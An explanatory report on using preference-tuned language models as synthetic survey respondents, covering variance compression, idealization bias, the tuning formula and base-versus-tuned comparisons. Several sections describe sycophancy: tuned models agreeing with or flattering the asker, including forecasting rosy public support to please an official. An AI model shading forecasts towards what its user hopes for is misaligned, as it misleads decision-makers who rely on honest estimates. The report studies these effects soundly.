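# Risks of using preference-tuned language models to forecast public reaction to policy

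## Synthetic respondents, preference tuning and what counts as a rosy forecast

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey, or react to a proposal, as a described person would. Many such answers form a synthetic sample. The practice is often called "silicon sampling". The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that interviews only real people, describes it as asking AI what the public thinks instead of asking people themselves. Much of the appeal is speed and price. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note that a survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a few calls to a model yield an approximation in minutes. They describe product teams that use synthetic respondents to choose features, marketers who pre-test messages on them, and policy analysts who want to gauge a population's reaction before committing resources.

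Synthetic respondents produce predictions about opinion, not new observations of people. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* makes this distinction central to its case against treating synthetic samples as polls. The predictions usually come from chatbot-type models, which developers train to give answers that human raters approve of, a different aim from describing what people think and do. This raises the worry that a government asking a chatbot about its own plan will get a more favourable forecast than the public's actual reaction would support.

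### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose a city's transport agency plans a daily charge on cars entering the centre and wants to know how many residents would support it. An analyst starts with a list of residents' characteristics, ideally from a real survey, so that the mix of ages, incomes and parties matches the city's. Each line describes one persona, such as a 61-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree, a middle income and moderate politics. Giving a language model these traits before asking it about the charge is called persona prompting.

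Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, a report for the survey firm Verasight, printed the full wording of a typical prompt. It contains the persona, the question and the permitted answers, and instructs the model to "act as a substitute for a human respondent" and give only the exact text of the answer that such a person would most likely choose. Morris sent it once for each of 1,500 real survey participants and reversed the order of the answer scale at random, as pollsters do. The agency's analyst would do the same and then count the answers. If 870 of the 1,500 are "support", the forecast is 58%.

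In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found 75 preprints since January 2023 that made substantial use of synthetic respondents. Of these, 66 collected the answers in small pieces, with a fresh prompt for each.

The analyst could also skip the personas and ask the model, in a single prompt, what percentage of residents would support the charge, which tends to be more accurate. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, put 84 policy questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for each of 20 demographic groups. In 1,299 of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, asking directly for the spread of answers came closer to a large US survey than simulating individuals did. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They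 Can Describe*, compared the two methods on 100 Pew questions with the larger GPT-4o. The share of answers that would have had to move to a different option to match the real survey was 46% with personas and 22% with the direct question.

Jang and colleagues also found the likely reason. They put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of the question-persona pairs they tested, the model gave the same answer every time. Real people of the same age, income and party disagree more than that. Variance compression, in which synthetic answers vary less than real ones, can distort totals as well as the spread of answers. If suburban drivers split 60 to 40 against the road charge and every suburban persona answers "oppose", the synthetic sample shows a divided group as unanimous. The same mechanism inflates support in any group that leans the other way, so flattery need not be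 the cause when a forecast overestimates support for a popular policy.

Some firms and researchers try to solve the problem with more data. They build digital twins, which are synthetic respondents each based on detailed information about one real person, such as that person's answers to dozens of earlier questions. But Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that synthetic surveys made of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly.

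### The first silicon samples

The practice began with US election surveys. In *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories for thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies. Each backstory included the person's ethnicity, sex, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete the sentence "In [year], I voted for..." and recorded the probability of each candidate's name.

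The simulated vote matched the participant's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although the model's training text ended in 2019. Argyle and colleagues call this ability to reproduce different groups' patterns of attitude algorithmic fidelity. However, party and ideology, when included in a backstory, are enough to predict most US presidential votes. Among pure independents, for whom those labels help least, agreement in 2020 was 53%, little better than chance. Forecasting reaction to a road charge is more like predicting independents' votes than partisans', because party determines few residents' views of the charge.

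### From base model to assistant

Argyle and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next word of text. A base model has no built-in tendency to be helpful or polite, so if it is given the opening of an angry letter about parking fees, it will most probably continue in the same angry tone.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and its stages vary. Jang and colleagues could examine the whole sequence in OLMo 2, an open model family. Its developers first trained the base model to imitate example answers, then applied preference tuning, and finally rewarded it for correct solutions to tasks that a program can check. In preference tuning, human raters, or a second model trained to predict their choices, pick the better of two answers to the same request. The training makes answers like the preferred one more probable,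 and over many thousands of comparisons the model's habits shift towards what raters like.

Raters' preferences are fairly well known. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, list prosocial wording, caution about possible harm, and widely acceptable choices. A rater judging an answer about a road charge can see whether it is clear, balanced and courteous, but cannot see whether 58% of the city's drivers would support the charge, and does not reward the model for getting that right. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) makes the general point that preference training fits a model to how people want models to behave, which may differ from how people behave.

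None of this proves that a tuned model forecasts badly. A model can produce polite text and still retain information about public opinion, and the success of the direct question in Jang and colleagues' tests suggests that much of that information remains after tuning.

### Four things a client may want forecast

"How will people respond?" covers at least four different quantities, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

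| Target | For the road charge | What the forecast must match |
|---|---|---|
| Level of support | How many residents favour it today? | A survey of real residents |
| Effect of a message | How many more favour it after reading a leaflet on air quality? | An experiment with a comparison group |
| Behaviour | How many cars stay away? | Traffic counts |
| Vote or sale | Does it win a referendum? How many passes sell? | Ballots or receipts |

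In Stockholm, opinion of the road charge before it began was very different from the later vote on keeping it. *Cure for Stockholm's Traffic Syndrome* (Naparstek, 2006) reports that 80% of residents opposed the charge in one newspaper poll before it began, and that 44% were in favour and 47% against in a survey in March 2006, during the trial. Streetsblog's *Stockholm Congestion Pricing Impacts* (2006) gives an early count of the fall in traffic, about 22%. In the September referendum, 51.3% voted to keep the charge. By the following March, 67% of people in a poll approved of the new government's decision to bring it back, according to Streetsblog's *Swedish Support for Congestion Charge at All Time High* (2007). A forecast of 20% support could have been accurate before the charge began but a poor guide to the referendum result. New York's planners started from a similar position. Streetsblog's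 *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) reports that 29% of state voters supported the city's $9 toll and 51% opposed it in the month before it took effect.

Descriptive fit is how well synthetic answers match the opinions people hold at one moment. A treatment effect is the change that a message, rule or price causes, measured against people who did not receive it. Causal fidelity is how well a model recovers the treatment effects found in real experiments. Good descriptive fit does not guarantee causal fidelity. A model could correctly put today's support for the road charge at 40% and still predict that a leaflet will add ten points when it adds one. This danger is realistic because *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated people changed their beliefs more readily than real ones.

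Forecasts of sales raise a further difficulty, since most tests use stated intentions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method that Colgate-Palmolive helped to develop, which reproduced the ranking of 57 personal-care products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. A firm choosing which product to launch needs the ranking. A firm deciding how many units to make needs the level, and a ranking can be perfect while every level is too high. Elections at least supply a hard count, and in 14 US Senate races of 2026 a synthetic sample missed the margin by a typical 8.3 points against 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

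### Measuring a tilt

A rosy forecast errs in the direction its commissioner hopes for, such as by predicting too much support, compliance or demand. To detect rosiness, the analyst has to keep the plus or minus sign of each error, which is the forecast minus the true value.

Suppose a model forecasts public support for three policies that an agency wants to introduce. It overstates support for the first by 9 percentage points and for the second by 7, and understates support for the third by 4. The mean absolute error is (9 + 7 + 4) / 3, or 6.7 points, and the mean signed error is (9 + 7 − 4) / 3, or +4 points. The absolute error measures how far off a forecast typically is, but only the signed error shows that the forecasts overstate support for the agency's policies on average. Three policies are still too few to prove a systematic bias. With errors this scattered, the standard error of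 the average is about 4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a result of +4.

Argyle and colleagues' election results show the opposite pattern, with errors that did not consistently favor either party. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, while survey participants reported 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%. The errors were −1.3, −4.5 and +6.0 points. They average 3.9 points in absolute size, but the signed average is close to zero because the overestimate in 2020 offsets the two earlier underestimates.

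The sign of the error shows whether a forecast is rosy only once the analyst has written down what the client hopes for. If a transport agency wants traffic to fall, and the model predicts a fall of 30% when the real fall is 22%, the forecast minus the truth is −8 percentage points, but the forecast is still rosy. An overestimate of public support for the policy would please the agency but alarm a motorists' association that had paid for the study. Analysts can also correct a known bias by measuring the error on a smaller sample of real people and subtracting it from the synthetic estimate, which is called rectification.

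### An idealized public can still object

Idealization bias is the tendency to describe people as more reasonable or cooperative than they are, or as holding more socially approved views than they do. Li and colleagues measured a related bias, which they call benevolence bias, by comparing 18 models' answers with those of real people on 406 survey questions. All 18 leaned towards the more socially desirable answer and 17 towards the more harm-averse one, though the average shifts were small. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) similarly found that simulated group conversations contained more agreement, praise and optimism than human ones, and concluded that current models simulate how people wish to behave.

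Idealizing synthetic respondents makes a forecast rosy when the sponsor's plan is also the respectable choice, but it can also make a forecast too gloomy. An idealized driver may accept a road charge out of concern for clean air, or reject it out of concern for cleaners who commute by car at five in the morning. For a harsh measure, such as seizing the cars of people who do not pay the charge, a harm-averse synthetic public would probably show less support than the real one, giving the sponsor a gloomy forecast.

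Two transport simulations give conflicting evidence here. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) turned 514 German survey participants into personas and had GPT-4o mini update their support for ending sales of new combustion-engine cars over 16 simulated quarters. Each persona started with the participant's real answer on a six-point scale and was shown only the level of support in its state and the country. Support drifted upwards even without outside events, and with German prompts most personas that started mid-scale ended at the top. A sponsor of the phase-out would welcome that result, but nobody can yet compute its signed error because the simulated period runs to the end of 2028. News about unfair costs for poorer households moved at least one persona back to the middle.

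*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a referendum on bus fares, a sales tax and driver fees in Chicago and Houston. Although the GPT-4o agents gave their reasons in a uniformly positive tone, they were more averse to taxes than the conventional planning model used as the benchmark. Because the benchmark was itself a model, the study cannot show whether real voters would have been more willing to pay than the agents were.

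### Two questions to keep apart

Showing that synthetic forecasts are systematically rosy would not show that preference tuning makes them so, as a result from Morris illustrates. In June 2025 Verasight asked real Americans about limiting cities' power to pass restrictive zoning rules, so that developers could build more homes. The question was an out-of-sample test, meaning that the model could not have seen the answers in training. Among real respondents, 28% supported the policy, 43% opposed it and 29% were unsure. In the synthetic sample, 59% supported it, 41% opposed it and no one was unsure.

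For a sponsor of zoning reform, that is a signed error of +31 points. The error shrinks to about +20 when counting only the real people who took a side, but the synthetic public still backs a reform that the real public, on balance, does not. The same method underestimated President Trump's job approval, at 39% against a real 42%, an error in the unfavourable direction for the White House. Testing whether the method produces rosy forecasts therefore requires many forecasts, with the client's preferred outcome specified beforehand and each forecast compared with the real result.

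The zoning error also has several possible causes. The model almost never chose "don't know". The personas gave age, income and party but not whether the person owned a home. The topic was too new for the training text to contain much opinion about it. Preference tuning may or may not have contributed, and a chatbot's forecast alone is not enough to separate these explanations. Testing the effect of tuning requires a comparison in which only the tuning differs, such as giving the same prompt to a base model and its tuned version.

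## Why preference tuning could tilt a forecast

The standard theory of preference tuning gives an exact rule for how far tuning moves the probability of an answer. Under that rule, if raters mildly prefer supportive answers, tuning can turn a predicted minority in favour of a policy into a large predicted majority. An equally mild preference for critical answers has the opposite effect, so the theory gives a reason to expect tilted forecasts, but not necessarily ones that overstate support.

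### The tuning formula

A developer who tunes a model wants answers that earn a high reward, a number that stands for how much raters like an answer. The developer also wants the model to stay close to its starting point. The standard objective trades one aim against the other:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(tuned model, base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's tuned probability to its base probability, averaged over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing. Beta (β) is the weight on the KL penalty, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one lets the reward dominate. Strictly, the starting point is the model just before preference tuning, but treating it as the base model keeps the examples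 simple.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, the logarithm of an answer's tuned probability equals the logarithm of its base probability, plus its reward divided by beta, plus a constant. Removing the logarithms gives:

tuned probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

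With only two possible answers, Z cancels out, and the tuned odds equal the base odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β), where the reward gap is the reward for one answer minus the reward for the other. Suppose a base model, prompted as a resident, supports the city's road charge with a probability of 45%, and the supportive answer earns 0.5 more reward than the opposing one. The base odds of support are 45 to 55, or 0.82. If β is 1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65, and the probability of support rises to 57%. If β is 0.25, the factor is exp(2), or 7.4, and the probability rises to 86%. All of these inputs are hypothetical.

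The same multiplication can also compress the variance of the answers. Two simulated residents drawn at random would disagree 49.5% of the time under the base model, but only 24% of the time with beta at 0.25. With beta at 1, they would still disagree 49% of the time, even though the forecast has moved by 12 points and the apparent majority has changed. A forecast can therefore be tilted even when the simulated answers vary about as much as the base model's.

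A gap of 0.5 is not large. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two rewards into the share of raters who prefer each answer. Under this formula, set out in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025), a gap of 0.5 corresponds to about 62% of raters preferring the supportive answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) combines the two formulas and proves that when a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, that answer's tuned probability is proportional to its base probability times p^(1/β).

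Developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. In Slocum and colleagues' example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, beta is 0.1, and the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. At the same beta, the road charge would have 99% support. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the optimal model always gives the answer with the highest reward.

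Real models are less extreme than the formula predicts, because it describes the end point of perfect training with unlimited data. Jang and colleagues, for example, found heavy but far from total repetition in GPT-4o's answers. Later training also does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs were sometimes more diverse than the data they should have matched, depending on the model and the dataset.

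### Raters who like respectable answers

The formula doesn't specify which answer earns the higher reward. It could be the more respectable one. A rater who compares "I'd pay it, the air near the school is terrible" with "I don't care about the air, I just want to park" may well prefer the first, even if the second is closer to what many drivers think.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human participants on judgements of this kind. In one experiment, about 500 people in Germany played a landlord and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a flat. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's gender, job, hobbies and other traits to isolate the effect of each. People rated trans women 0.21 points below otherwise similar men who were not trans, whereas the tuned version of Llama 3.1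 70B rated them 0.05 points above.

A general bias in favour of these groups does not explain the pattern, since the models still wrote more toxic continuations of Wikipedia text about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour that the models learned in post-training. If so, a rent subsidy "for refugees" should get more simulated support than the same subsidy defined by an income limit. The role of post-training remains a hypothesis because the researchers tuned no models themselves and the base models they tested gave many unusable answers.

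Idealization may also begin before any tuning. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of some activity, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number differed from the average in the direction of the ideal. This is weak evidence, because many of the first numbers were close to 3 regardless of the question, such as 3.2 for hours of sleep in a night and 3.7 for calories in a day. The ideal was below the average in 30 of the categories, so a tendency to give small numbers would produce much the same result. In the six categories where the ideal was above the average, the first number shifted toward the ideal in only two.

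Their second experiment is more convincing. GPT-4 was given a list of 100 figures for weekly hours of "glubbing", an invented hobby that the prompt described as healthy, as unhealthy, or without judgement. GPT-4 reported the average accurately each time, but when it gave a number spontaneously, that number shifted towards whatever the prompt had presented as good. A later version of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same shift in areas such as public health and economic trends.

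Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute the ideals to the first stage of training or to the prompt. But GPT-4 is a tuned model, so their tests cannot show whether a base model's samples would drift as far toward an ideal. GPT-4 gave accurate averages but idealized samples, which fits the finding that asking a model directly for a percentage tends to work better than having it simulate individuals.

### Raters who like agreement

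Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants, even when the facts point elsewhere. Of the possible sources of a reward gap, it has the most developed theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the tuning formula and ask when it makes agreement with a mistaken user more common. (They use beta for the inverse of the quantity here, so their larger betas mean stronger tuning.)

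The analysis sorts the base model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescales them all by a common factor Z. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average value of exp(reward / β). When tuning is gentle, it is enough to compare the average rewards.

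The strength of tuning can change the direction of the bias, because strong tuning can favor a few exceptional answers over those with a higher average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and one in ten earns 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and gentle tuning with beta at 10 makes it more common. Stronger tuning with beta at 1 makes agreement less common, because it greatly increases the share of corrections that earn 5.

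The size of the shift also depends on how uncertain the base model was. With beta at 1, a gap of 0.5 adds 12 points to predicted support of 45% but only about one point to predicted support of 2%. A model is probably least certain about policies too new to have produced much public argument, and officials have the most reason to ask for a forecast on those same policies.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. If raters favour agreeing answers over corrective ones on average, measured in log-odds, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reward agreement. This can happen even if raters favour neither side of a political debate, as long as they prefer answers that back whatever view the user has expressed.

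To test the theory, the researchers used factual questions in which the user also offered a wrong guess or challenged a correct answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As a simple substitute for tuning, they then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction scored higher. A model tuned by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

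The test supports the predicted direction of the effect, but it has two limitations. The agreeing and corrective answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have given higher scores for an encouraging style as well as for agreement. The test also used factual questions with correct answers, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, which are quite different from guessing how a city will vote.

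The choice of rater also matters, because some developers use a language model instead of people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user's opinion. Human judges chose the flattering answer about half the time, and reward models trained on preference data behaved similarly. Chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A model tuned on chatbots' verdicts could therefore become more sycophantic than one tuned on people's.

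### Raters who like familiar text

Raters also like text that sounds typical. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. For each unit of log-probability, the reward rose by 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used.

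In the tuning formula, a preference for typical text raises the base probabilities to a power equal to 1 plus the strength of the preference divided by beta. With a strength of 0.57 and beta at 0.25, the power is about 3.3. A policy with 45% support in the base model then falls to 34%, while one with 55% rises to 66%. These figures are only an illustration, because the strength was estimated from ratings of ordinary chatbot answers, not survey answers. It is more certain that the preference exaggerates the lead of whichever side was already ahead, so it tilts the forecast in the sponsor's favor only when the policy was already popular.

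### Playing a resident and advising an official

The way an analyst asks for a forecast affects which biases can distort it. A persona prompt with neutral wording expresses no wish about the road charge, so sycophancy should have little effect. A bias toward respectable or typical answers can still affect every simulated resident.

The other way is to ask for advice. An official might write, "We're about to launch a road charge that will transform the city centre. How will residents react?" The official clearly hopes the charge will be popular, and forecasting broad support is a way of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues' definition of a stance includes views that a user only implies through framing or tone, so the model could reassure the official without being asked to. If a motorists' association asked about the "latest tax on drivers", the same mechanism would lower the forecast of support.

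When an analyst pastes the sponsor's description of a policy into a persona prompt, the prompt contains promotional language. A favourable answer could then come from the model's tendency to agree with the text, or it could realistically reflect how a resident would respond to a persuasive leaflet.

### What each mechanism predicts

Idealization should make synthetic support too high for policies that seem kind or responsible, such as free bus passes for pensioners, and too low for those that seem punitive or selfish, such as seizing the cars of people who do not pay a road charge. Sycophancy should shift support toward the answer the asker wants, whatever the policy.

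| Policy | What the asker hopes to hear | Error from idealization | Error from sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free bus passes | The public is in favour | Support too high | Support too high |
| Free bus passes | The public is against | Support too high | Support too low |
| Seizing cars | The public is in favour | Support too low | Support too high |
| Seizing cars | The public is against | Support too low | Support too low |

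The second and third rows help distinguish the two mechanisms, which would bias the forecast in opposite directions there. A government that tests only generous policies it wants to introduce covers just the first row, where it could find an optimistic bias without learning the cause.

A fair test would put each policy to the model twice, changing only the asker's stated view, and compare both forecasts with a real survey. The difference between the two forecasts measures sycophancy. If their average is still too high for kind policies and too low for harsh ones, idealization is the better explanation. People who have not seen the results must sort the policies into kind and harsh. Otherwise an analyst could attribute any error on the road charge, which improves air quality but is hard on low-paid drivers, to idealization by choosing the label afterwards.

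### Rival explanations

A forecast can be too optimistic even if the reward gap is zero, because the base model's 45% may be wrong. People who write at length about road pricing, such as planners, campaigners and angry columnists, are not a random sample of residents. Weeber and colleagues cite research that found political leanings in the text that base models learn from. If skewed text is the cause, the base model should make the same error as its tuned version.

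Out-of-date training text could have a similar effect. A model trained mainly on text about Stockholm after its referendum could overestimate support for a new road charge elsewhere, while training mainly on text about the earlier opposition could lead it to underestimate that support. These errors should be largest where opinion has moved most since the training cutoff, and their direction should not depend on which answer the user wants.

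Personas can also leave out a trait that matters, such as whether a resident drives to work, and the model then fills the gap with a stereotype. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study of European survey data, which concluded that synthetic respondents' answers reflect assumptions about a country rather than individual attitudes. If weak personas cause the error, adding car ownership to the prompt should reduce it.

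A clear difference between a base model and the finished chatbot would not show that preference tuning caused it, because the chatbot has also gone through other stages of post-training. Variance compression would not show this either, since *On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports a loss of diversity from a different training method.

### The unknown reward gap

Theory does not determine the size or sign of the reward gap for a real policy question. In the road-charge example with beta at 0.25, the formula allows a gap of +0.5, which turns 45% support into 86%, as readily as a gap of −0.5, which turns it into 10%.

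Forecasters also can't safely guess the direction of the tilt from a general impression of what raters are like. Yang had seven public reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from Pew surveys, and compared the results with the views of 60 groups of Americans. The closest match was with people from the South and people with less formal education, which would surprise someone who thinks of chatbots as educated progressives. Prompts that asked for another group's perspective did not correct the mismatch.

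Raters' judgements are also unstable on the kind of question that matters here. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from preference datasets. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Two developers who gave the same instructions to different raters could get different reward gaps for the same policy.

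Yang's method could measure the gap for a road charge in any public reward model. Commercial chatbots are harder to examine because some developers keep their reward models private. A model may also behave differently on survey prompts if its training included few of them. Researchers therefore have to infer the effect of tuning from these chatbots' answers.

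## Laboratory comparisons of base models with their tuned versions

Researchers can measure how tuning affects a forecast by giving the same task to a base model and to the assistant built from it, then scoring both against real people's responses. The two models share their pretraining text and can receive the same personas, so any difference between their scores must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them.

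Base models are hard to compare with their tuned versions because a base model continues a text, while an assistant follows instructions. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, gave the same unfinished sentences to six open models and their tuned versions. About two-thirds of the tuned models' completions included remarks in the voice of an AI assistant, compared with fewer than 1% of the base models'. Adding an instruction to avoid such remarks cut the share to about a quarter. Researchers therefore either use the same prompt and put one model at a disadvantage, or adapt the prompt and change it along with the model.

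### Predicting individual choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of paired tests in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They gathered transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments into a dataset, Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. Each model reads the transcript up to each keypress and assigns a probability to each possible response.

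The researchers scored the models by negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's actual response, averaged over all responses. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an 80% chance that a resident supports the road charge scores 0.22 if she does and 1.61 if she opposes it.

This measure penalizes overconfidence heavily but does not show the direction of an error. If 60% of residents support the charge, a model that puts the chance of support at 60% for every resident scores 0.67 on average, and one that puts it at 99% scores 1.85. Estimates of 75% and 44% score almost the same, 0.73 and 0.72, although the first overstates support by 15 points and the second understates it by 16.

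On this measure, post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average loss was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

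These effects are very small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means a random base-model score beats a random tuned-model score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The loss is consistent across models, but a forecaster would hardly notice it in a single prediction.

However, the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. Four generations of one model family are weak evidence for a general trend, but they suggest that results from older models may understate the problem.

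Tuned models also give less varied answers, which could explain why they predict people's responses less well even if tuning left their most likely response unchanged. Binz and colleagues tested this by counting how often each model's most likely response matched the person's. If tuning had only made the models more certain, this accuracy should have stayed the same or risen. It fell, so reduced variety cannot be the whole explanation.

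Adding personas did very little to improve predictions of a participant's responses. The researchers placed a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 for both base and tuned models. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier responses, which probably predict the next keypress better than nationality does. Party membership predicts votes much better than age predicts keypresses, so personas may be more useful for partisan questions.

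Further training can make models more or less human-like, depending on what it rewards. Centaur is a version of Llama that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. On new tasks it gained 0.28, twice as much as models lost on average from training for reasoning.

Few of the tasks in Psych-201 resemble a reaction to policy. They include gambling, memory tests and word recognition, and the largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks. The closest are games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, which is somewhat like paying a road charge.

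### First reactions and repeated decisions

A public response to a policy also develops over time. A driver who pays the road charge in the first month may stop when the neighbours get away without paying. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, where earlier rounds can affect later choices. The players split sums of money, haggled over prices, decided whether to believe a seller, or chose between cooperating and defecting over ten rounds.

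For each decision, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to a response such as "accept" and measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. When both models received identical plain-text prompts, the ratio was still 5 to 1.

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allowed 480 possible comparisons. The researchers dropped about half, either because a model rarely produced a valid decision or because neither model predicted people well. Base models still did better than their tuned versions under all the other cut-offs the researchers tried for dropping comparisons.

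The base models often had a large advantage. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using the base version instead of the tuned one raised the correlation by a median of 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but by only 0.11 in the games of cooperation and coordination.

The result reversed when the decisions had no history behind them.

| Decision | Base model predicts better | Tuned model predicts better |
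|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 pairs | 61 pairs |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The tuned models' first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance, but their leads in bargaining, one-shot games and lotteries are not. Because tuned models led in these settings, tuning cannot simply have erased knowledge about people.

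Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards what people ought to do. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with that solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In multi-round games, people start to retaliate, return favours and bluff after a few rounds, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

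A survey taken on the day a city announces a road charge resembles the first round of a game, so a tuned model may be a reasonable choice for forecasting it. The response over the following months is more like a repeated game, because drivers see their bills, learn who got an exemption and find out whether the buses improved. If the laboratory results carry over, a tuned model would be worse at predicting who keeps paying and who starts to evade the charge.

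These laboratory results may not carry over to forecasts of public reaction to policy. Opinion about a road charge has no textbook solution, so tuned models may predict first reactions to it less well than they predict choices between lotteries. In the later rounds, the models also saw what had happened earlier in the game, while a forecaster working before a policy's launch must simulate the early months too. The base models' advantage might shrink if they had to generate that history themselves. The human players also faced language models as opponents, though mostly without knowing it.

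### Opinion questions

Paired comparisons of base and tuned models on opinion questions began with Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of different groups of Americans, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci matched people earning under $30,000 slightly better than those earning over $100,000, at 0.801 against 0.777. The tuned text-davinci-003 matched the higher-income group slightly better, at 0.708 against 0.692.

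Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards wealthier and more liberal people. The tuned model matched both income groups worse than the base model did, but its score fell less for the wealthier group. The tuned model also put approval of President Biden above 99%, so anyone who relied on it, whether in the White House or among his opponents, would have greatly overestimated his support.

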